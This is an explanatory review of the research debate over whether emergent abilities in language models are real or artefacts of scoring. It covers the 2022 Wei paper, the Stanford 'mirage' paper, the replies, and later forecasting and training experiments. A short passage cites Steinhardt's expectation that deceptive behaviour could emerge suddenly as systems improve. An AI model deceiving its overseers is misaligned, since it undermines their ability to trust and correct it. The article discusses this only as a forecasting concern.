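# The Debate over Emergent Abilities in Language Models after the Stanford "Mirage" Paper

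## The 2022 claim and the Stanford paper's re-scoring of the evidence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), from Stanford University, argued that many of the jumps in performance came from how researchers had scored the answers. People on both sides have since tended to conflate three questions: whether a jump depends on how answers are scored, whether anyone can predict it from smaller models, and whether something changes abruptly inside the model. Evidence on one of these questions often does little to answer the others.

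A language model handles text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a digit. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the right one. Researchers track progress with the loss, which for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The pre-training loss is the average over the training text. It falls very regularly with scale, meaning the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the amount of computation. The loss follows a power law, so plotting it against scale on logarithmic axes gives a straight line.

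### The claim of 2022

Performance on a particular task can differ sharply from that line. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models from OpenAI. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. The paper treats this jump as consistent with the smooth loss, because a single task is a tiny part of what a model does and is harder to predict than its overall performance, just as one day's weather is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

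Based on such observations, Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, call an ability emergent when small models lack it, large models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not have predicted it. On a graph, performance stays at the level of guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above that level.

Several of the 2022 paper's curves come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. On its arithmetic test, GPT-3 scores close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, and LaMDA, a Google model family, until 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice exams in subjects such as history, law and mathematics, models from three families do no better than guessing at about 10 billion parameters or fewer, but much better at 70 to 280 billion. On the Word in Context test, which asks for the intended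 meaning of a word, the largest GPT-3 did not beat chance when shown a single example. GPT-3's makers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so more scale was enough.

Techniques could also count as emergent. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a popular account by Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani, describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before answering. On grade-school mathematics problems, the technique worsened the performance of small models and substantially improved that of large ones.

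Wei then counted the cases in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*: 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from other papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. The total depends a good deal on judgement, since two of the 2022 authors sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand, and on which models existed. For example, 44 of the MMLU subjects first rise above chance with the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model family. The next smaller version has 7 billion parameters, so the rise could have come anywhere in that tenfold gap. The threshold for a task also varies between models. Wei and colleagues note that on 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beats chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion do not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

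Safety researchers worried that if dangerous skills could appear suddenly, a developer who found none in a small model would learn little about the next one. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, gave hacking as an example of a skill that could enable misuse before anyone had time to respond, and he expected deceptive behaviour to emerge as systems got better at planning. He estimated that new capabilities took six months to five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often need years or decades to react. Ganguli and colleagues likewise warned that harmful capabilities absent from small models might appear in larger ones and be hard to anticipate.

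### Doubts about scoring before the Stanford paper

People have suspected since the 2022 claim was made that scoring had something to do with the jumps. Most of the reported cases rely on all-or-nothing scores. Exact string match gives 1 if the model's output is identical to the target, and multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. Both give 0 otherwise, so neither measures improvement in answers that are still wrong.

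Aarohi Srivastava and colleagues, who assembled BIG-Bench, had already found in 2022 that the log-probability of the right answer can improve smoothly with scale while accuracy jumps. Wei describes this finding in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics in which he maintains that exact match is often what people want from a model. The BIG-Bench team had also devised a measure of "breakthroughness" for tasks with sudden gains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the jumps disappeared when the team switched to smoother scores with partial credit.

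Wei and colleagues warned that exact string match on long answers may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump, they plotted the loss on the right answers beside the usual score. As the BIG-Bench team had found, the loss was already improving in smaller models while the usual score was still near chance. For the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, they also compared the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options. These moved together in smaller models and separated only at about the scale where accuracy rose, so the earlier improvement in loss did not mean that the models could tell right options from wrong ones.

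In the other check, Wei and colleagues re-scored three text-producing tasks with every score BIG-Bench offered, including some that give partial credit. Among these were BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference text, and ROUGE, which in one common version measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. The jumps remained, and Wei and colleagues concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was "at best an incomplete explanation". They could not say what the rest was.

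### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues made the suspicion precise enough to test. Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, $N$, and suppose that the loss per token, $\ell$, falls as a power law:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, that probability is

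$$p = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

and it creeps up towards 1 as the models grow. Nothing jumps so far. Now consider a task whose answer is $L$ tokens long, such as a sum with $L$ digits. If the scorer demands that every token be right, and if an error in one token makes an error in another no more or less likely, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

A scorer who prefers partial credit can use the token edit distance, the number of tokens that one must add, remove or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving aside answers of the wrong length, the expected number is

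$$\text{wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

Accuracy raises $p$ to a power, whereas the edit distance only multiplies the error rate by a constant. For a five-token answer the difference looks like this:

| Chance $p$ of a correct token | Loss per token | Accuracy, $p^5$ | Expected wrong tokens, $5(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
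| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Raising $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5 removes one wrong token per answer but increases accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 1.5 wrong tokens per answer and increases accuracy by 30 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would think the first improvement was negligible.

Small tests make this worse. At $p = 0.3$ a model gets about one answer in 400 fully right, so a test with 100 questions has a roughly 78% chance of showing no correct answers. The researcher records zero and concludes that the ability is absent. With 10,000 questions the same model would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution and add that large models are scarce. If a family has only one or two, the climb between them takes up a single segment of the graph.

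ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of Stanford seminar slides, rewrites accuracy as a function of $x = \log N$. With $a = -\alpha$, it becomes $\exp(-Ae^{-ax})$, an S-shaped curve. A longer answer increases $A$, which shifts the curve to the right and leaves more of the small models near zero accuracy, but the curve's steepness on that axis depends on the exponent $a$. The formula therefore gives a jump as sharp as the published ones only where the loss on the task itself falls quickly with model size. Task loss is different from pre-training loss, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, and it may not fall smoothly even when pre-training loss does.

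### Three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, because outsiders could query its models. OpenAI offered four versions at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, each model had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy showed the familiar pattern, staying near zero and then jumping as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually from each model to the next. Edit distance rose roughly in proportion to answer length, as $L(1-p)$ implies.

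Next they went back to accuracy and generated more test questions. All four models now scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts. This is strong evidence against one part of the 2022 claim, because the smaller models already had some ability on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that accuracy rises gradually with model size. The graph in which accuracy looks smooth has a logarithmic vertical axis, which Berti and colleagues object flattens jumps. Accuracy on the longer answers still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. The two largest models also differ in size by a factor of 26, and the data don't show how accuracy changes between them.

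For other families Schaeffer and colleagues had to work from published results, and they turned to BIG-Bench. If emergence belonged to a model and a task, they reasoned, it ought to show up under any reasonable score. They looked for it with a measure that the BIG-Bench team had devised, the emergence score. For results $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in order of model size it is

$$\pm\,\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

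with a plus sign if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. The total rise, in other words, counts for more when the typical step between neighbouring sizes is small. Of the 39 scores that BIG-Bench tasks use as their preferred ones, at most 5 showed any possible emergence. Wei's hand-made labels gave a similar answer. The cases he had marked as emergent fell under only 4 of the 39 scores, and more than 92% of them under just two, multiple-choice grade and exact string match.

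The 92% is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, because most emergent cases would then fall there whatever the cause. The count of 5 is also open to question because it depends on the choice of cut-off. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues recognised emergence only above an emergence score of 100, and a cut-off of 20 might have been just as reasonable. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would see a jump there, but the emergence score is 8.5, too low even for the looser cut-off. A long flat stretch raises the emergence score more than a large jump does, and a model family with few sizes has little room for one.

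LaMDA's answers were available through BIG-Bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could also re-score them directly. They took tasks on which its performance jumped under multiple-choice grade and scored them with the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives the options and the true answer, so lower is better. For a question with two options, the paper uses $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability on the correct option. Suppose $q$ rises from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.55 across three models of increasing size. Multiple-choice grade goes 0, 0, 1, because only the largest model gives the correct option the higher probability, while the Brier score goes 0.49, 0.30, 0.20.

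That is the Stanford paper's clearest result on multiple-choice questions, but it is a small one. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in it and say that one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the original score either, although Wei's list classes it as emergent. Du and colleagues object that a falling Brier score does not always mean a model is getting better at the task.

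In 2022, Wei and colleagues still found jumps when they used scores that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues respond in an appendix that two of these scores, BLEU and ROUGE, are harsher than they appear. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for sequences of one, two, three and four words and takes a root, so an output with no matching four-word sequence gets zero even if it is otherwise good. In simulations, a small increase in the error rate per token, say from 5% to 10%, made both scores drop sharply. This considerably weakens the 2022 check, though the appendix leaves out BLEURT, a third partial-credit score that Wei and colleagues used.

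In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce sudden jumps deliberately by choosing harsh scores. They used image models because they knew of no reports of sudden abilities there. They trained autoencoders, small networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers scored the networks by the share of pictures whose error lay below a fixed cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly for some cut-offs. They got the same effect from networks that classify handwritten digits and from others that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that the choice of score can produce a jump, but not that it produced the ones reported in language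 models. The evidence for that has to come from the arithmetic and BIG-Bench results.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that some of the published jumps were flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about 10 model families. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure is about a million), and a few of them will show a jump by chance.

### What the Stanford authors concede

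The formula $p^L$ assumes that errors in neighbouring tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues know to be false. In a long addition, for example, one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. If errors always occurred together, a model would get a five-token answer right as often as a single token, and accuracy would equal $p$. Real answers lie somewhere between these two cases. The formula also treats the chance of an error as constant, though it varies along the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues keep the formula because they judge by eye that its curves resemble the published ones.

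The Stanford researchers could not query Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, which were closed to outsiders at the time. Those three families account for 96 of the 125 emergent tasks on Wei's list, so nobody outside Google and DeepMind could re-score the original answers in most of the claimed cases. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" adds that the best way to score a model may depend on what people want from it, and that human judgement might itself have thresholds. The Stanford seminar slides go further, suggesting that many capabilities people care about may not be smooth functions of the probability of single tokens.

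Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions. In the preprint of May 2023, they wrote that the choice of score was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". They changed the phrase to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the version for NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference that named it an Outstanding Paper. They state in both versions that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. In the final version, they also allow that some abilities might really appear abruptly, for instance because the power law behind them has a break in it, while others only seem to jump because of the score.

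## Replies to the paper and attempts to forecast the jumps

Wei answered the critics in 2023, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps turn into smooth curves under a different metric, but not that this makes them unimportant, and he had seen no good evidence that it made them easier to predict.

### Wei's arguments

Wei sees little use in giving partial credit for wrong answers to arithmetic questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, he thinks any rule for giving it credit would be arbitrary. This is a good reason to keep using exact match, but Schaeffer and colleagues never asked anyone to give it up. They write that the task and the score are separate choices in building a test, and that a researcher who chooses accuracy needs enough questions to measure it. When they added questions, they found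 that GPT-3's smaller versions got some sums exactly right, a result that holds even if exact match is the only score that matters.

Wei's next example, which is more damaging, is a BIG-Bench task that involves converting text to or from the International Phonetic Alphabet. On this task, even the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. The Stanford explanation assumes that the error rate per token changes "smoothly, continuously and predictably" with scale. If the error rate itself bends sharply, scoring can't be the whole cause. A single task is enough to refute the preprint's phrase "likely wholly responsible" as a general claim, though it doesn't show how common such kinks are. The final version of the paper allows for breaks in the power law, so it is compatible with Wei's example.

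Wei also repeats that several partial-credit scores jumped at the same model size as exact-match scores. The Stanford appendix only partly addresses this.

Other critics had attributed the jumps to the graphs' logarithmic horizontal axis. Wei replotted one graph with a linear axis, and the jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. He grants that accuracy might rise continuously if someone trained models of every intermediate size, but the flat stretch before the rise would still not help anyone predict it. On some tasks, accuracy even falls over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The Stanford formula can't produce that shape, because $p^L$ always rises when $p$ rises.

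The part of Wei's reply that mattered most for later research is his point that a smooth score would be very significant if it let researchers forecast the all-or-nothing one. He suggests they might do this by recording the loss and accuracy of small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and converting that loss into an accuracy, but nobody had shown that this worked. Schaeffer and colleagues call their smooth curves "predictable", but the predictions they tested were about the effects of changing the choice of score, the number of questions or the length of the answer. They never forecast a larger model's results from those of smaller ones.

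### Tasks with many steps

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the Stanford analysis but thinks that not all jumps are a mirage. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period.

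Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a series of steps in which one mistake can ruin everything that follows. If a task has 20 steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. The Stanford formula for long answers uses the same arithmetic, but Barak draws a different conclusion from it. When the task is adding numbers, a researcher knows the parts of the answer and can score each digit. For a harder task, people may not know how to break it into simpler parts until they have solved it, so they can't give partial credit. Barak concludes that even someone who can forecast a model's loss precisely may be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation can't.

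### The dispute over the word "emergence"

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that most of this literature misuses the term "emergent". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it allows a new and much shorter description of the system that still predicts what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for instance, describes a liquid by bulk quantities such as pressure rather than by the position of each molecule. This definition does not require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: abrupt transitions, new organisation that comes from adding components, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and skills that carry over from one task to another. An abrupt transition counts only if the resulting organisation allows a new description.

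By this standard, neither a jump in accuracy nor smoothing it away is evidence about emergence, and researchers would have to look inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues add that language models take in a huge amount of structure from their training text, unlike a crystal, whose properties arise from simple atoms interacting. Much of what people call emergence in these models could therefore be described in more familiar terms, such as learning or compression.

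This complaint about terminology is fair, and it helps separate internal changes in a model from changes in its scores. But it does little to settle the safety worry that developers will fail to foresee a dangerous ability, whatever they call it.

### Early forecasts, 2023–2024

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to forecast jumps without changing the score. Like Wei, they defend exact match, because a smoother score doesn't explain why the score people care about rises suddenly. But they agree with the Stanford paper that ordinary tests are too coarse. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question repeatedly until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times. If $r$ successes take $K$ attempts, the estimated chance of success is $r/K$. A model that succeeds once in 50,000 attempts would almost certainly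 score zero on a normal test, but PassUntil can detect its ability.

Hu and colleagues assumed that the chance of success follows a curve much like the Stanford one:

$$P(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$$

If so, $\log(-\log P)$ plotted against $\log N$ gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and forecast the largest from those with up to 1.5 billion. Their most refined method fits a separate curve to each question:

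| Test | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), series 1 | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The error is largest, at 19%, on Emoji Movie, the test researchers usually cite as an example of a jump. The forecasts also cover a short range, since the target model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used to make them. The target model still fails at least 94% of the time on every test, so the forecasts only cover performance before the steep rise.

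Hu and colleagues also found that success grew faster than their formula allows on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up unusual patterns from a few examples. They could fit a curve to these tasks only after seeing the results. Multi-step reasoning doesn't explain the faster growth, because they prove that if each step follows the formula, success on the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula, as the hardest step eventually limits it. Barak's chains of steps might therefore be possible to forecast after all, if someone can measure the tiny success rates of small models on the whole task.

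PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Accuracy on these tests also tracks training computation less closely than the log-probability of the right answer does. Schaeffer, the lead author of the Stanford paper, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed this a year later in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. That figure dropped to about 40% when they calculated the right answer's share of the probability among the listed options, and it dropped further when they used accuracy.

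Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, and fluctuations in these probabilities don't cancel out in the average.

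The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that using it didn't restore the lost correlation. The same score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023. A score can evidently remove a jump from a graph without making the result easier to forecast, which supports Wei's distinction between the two.

Flat accuracy may also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave multiple-choice tests to 56 models and sorted the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. On hard questions, performance fell with scale before it rose. For example, on a physics question about where heat "doesn't flow from", small models gave the right option the lowest probability, apparently because they failed to account for the negation. On easy questions, performance rose,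 fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its final rise, at about the scale where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

Wu and Lo extended separate curves for easy and hard questions past the jump and averaged them. On MMLU, the average captured the coming rise, which a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed. But they located the jump by looking at the full graph, and they chose types of curve to suit the shapes they had already seen. Their method is therefore more useful for explaining known jumps than for showing that anyone could have forecast them.

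Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, set a stricter test, in which only models still performing at chance could be used to forecast the pre-training loss at which performance would start to rise. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task itself, makes the rise begin in weaker models, and using more examples strengthens this effect. They fine-tuned checkpoints (copies saved part-way through training) of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on varying numbers of examples. They used the trend to estimate where the rise would begin without fine-tuning, and checked the estimate against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

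All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. Snell and colleagues held back the better checkpoints to see how early the method would work. It could forecast the jump 4.3 times ahead in computation on MMLU and 3.9 times ahead on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), but the lead was only 2.3 times on CoLA (grammar judgements) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues still saw jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, and Wu and Lo report the same for MMLU and arithmetic.

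An error of 0.1 in the loss can also correspond to a large error in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve the hard programming problems in the APPS benchmark at a loss about 0.15 below that of its 70-billion-parameter version. They estimate that this would take about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, but no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed to test the forecast.

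### Forecasts since 2025

In 2025 it was still unclear how often such forecasts would work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge. Results also depended heavily on the details of the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one team's results and followed a clean trend in another's, although both teams had trained models on some of the same text.

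The 39% applies to one simple form of curve, so the other tasks may still be predictable by other methods. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better techniques might overcome the difficulties. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that learns from the records of many earlier models. It reports an average error of 2.0 percentage points in forecasting accuracy on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. That average can still hide large errors on the few tasks where accuracy jumps.

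Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who wrote the Stanford paper, returned to the problem with a colleague in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The paper used Pythia, an open family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to forecast how often the largest model would solve GSM8K problems. Forecasts became reliable once the data included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's computation. The error was then about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, so the forecast for a model that solves 2% of problems would fall between 1.4% and 3%.

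They also tried almost exactly what Wei had proposed, using a smooth score, the probability a model gives to a correct worked solution, to forecast its success rate, which is based on all-or-nothing scoring. The relationship between the two was very stable and could be estimated from models that used 100,000 times less computation than the target. Yet the forecasts were about as accurate as those based on computation alone.

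The longest successful forecast of a jump came in November 2026 from a Stanford team that includes Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, both co-authors of Wei's 2022 paper. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give small models help until they start to succeed. The help can be the opening of a worked solution, a solution with some of its words hidden, or a stronger model's influence on the choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as extra scale. The team therefore fits both with one formula:

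$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

$C$ is the logarithm of model scale, $H$ is the amount of help, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve, and $F$ is the floor for weak models. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

The main trial used Delphi, an open family of models trained with between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. On GSM8K, every model below $10^{22}$ operations scores 2% or less, and the largest scores 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's computation. A standard curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models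 up to $10^{22}$ operations only reduced the error to 12 points. Hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families on GSM8K and two harder tests, AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam.

The method needs correct worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities that worry safety researchers most. It also needs data from carefully planned training runs. Van Adrichem's team trained most of the smaller Delphi models several times with different random seeds, which set chance elements such as the starting weights. With only one run per size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Of the five model families in the study, only Delphi was built for this kind of comparison.

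Another approach is to watch for changes inside a model during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed. All of them learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. A component that keeps track of the previous token formed first, and when it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). It typically formed about 15% of the training run before induction appeared. The method requires knowing in advance which internal change precedes an ability, and so far it has been shown to work only in small models.

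Smooth scores alone have not made jumps generally predictable. The best results come from predicting the all-or-nothing score itself, using repeated attempts, fine-tuning or hints to measure how close small models are to succeeding. On mathematics problems with known solutions, such forecasts now work for models with up to about a thousand times the computation of the small ones. On multiple-choice tests, the furthest demonstrated forecast from models still scoring at chance reaches about four times their computation. None of these studies has tested a forecast of open-ended abilities such as deception or hacking.

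## Training experiments on loss thresholds and random seeds

Most of the models that Wei and the Stanford researchers argued over came from companies that offered only a few sizes, used different training text and had usually trained each size once. Re-scoring the models' answers can show how much a jump in performance depends on the scoring method, but it can't separate the effects of size, training text and random variation between training runs. Researchers who train their own models can train different sizes on the same text, save checkpoints during training and repeat a run with new random seeds. They can also alter a model's internals to see what its abilities depend on.

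### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They used 3 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 2.5 trillion for the largest, and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 tasks, six in English and six similar ones in Chinese, ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to exams and mathematics problems. They also trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

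Models of different sizes fell on roughly the same curve when their performance was plotted against pre-training loss. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well if their losses were equal. When performance was plotted against computation instead, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tasks.

On eight tasks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese set of multiple-choice exams), GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models stayed close to guessing throughout.

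Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher pre-training loss lack and models with lower loss have. If $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ the threshold and 0 the level of guessing, then

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ roughly as

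$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and $N_0$ is a constant. Requiring $L(N) < \eta$ and solving for $N$ turns the loss threshold into a size threshold:

$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The formula helps explain why the 2022 paper found different critical sizes in different model families. More training text lowers $L_\infty$, so a smaller model can get below the threshold. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data. The critical size is also sensitive to the gap between $\eta$ and $L_\infty$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the gap multiplies the required size by about 1,000.

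### The Brier score and the level of chance

Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score, as the Stanford paper had done for LaMDA. For one question, their version of the score is

$$\sum_j (y_j - q_j)^2$$

where $q_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Suppose there are four options and each is right equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ on the rest, which averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. Its score is twice as good, yet neither model's answers depend on the question.

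Du and colleagues conclude that only a Brier score below 0.75 counts as ability. On both exams, the score was already falling before the loss reached 2.2, but it stayed at or above 0.75 until then. The probability of the right option also began to rise at a loss of 2.2.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA test. They suspect that the Stanford researchers averaged over the options instead of adding them up. If so, chance is 0.25 on a two-option question, and only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the re-scored tasks. For example, a score that falls smoothly from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20 drops below 0.25 only at the last step.

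A model can score above the line and still know something, because overconfidence also raises the score. A model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, scores 1.2. This matters little for MMLU and C-Eval, where accuracy was also at chance. Du and colleagues have shown that the Brier score can improve steadily while a model learns nothing about the questions, which makes the LaMDA result much weaker evidence.

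### Weighing the threshold

The evidence is weaker for mathematics than for exams. Du and colleagues scored both versions of GSM8K only by exact match, and the problems take several steps, so compounding errors could keep a slowly improving model's score near zero. Later forecasts drew on progress in models that solved 2% of the problems or fewer, which makes this explanation likely. For MMLU, by contrast, Snell and colleagues also found that a continuous score didn't remove the jump, as did Wu and Lo.

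Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss falls below 2.2, although Berti and colleagues describe this improvement as abrupt. The curve's slope changes at that threshold, but its height doesn't jump. Even so, a forecaster who had only the flat part of the curve couldn't predict the climb from it.

The loss threshold of 2.2 holds only for one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training texts aren't directly comparable, and suggest testing models on a shared public text with a correction for vocabulary size. They couldn't look for the threshold in other model families because the largest model in the open Pythia family doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta hadn't released LLaMA's checkpoints. Equal loss may not guarantee equal ability when the training text changes. Berti and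 colleagues cite an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had matching perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) but very different abilities.

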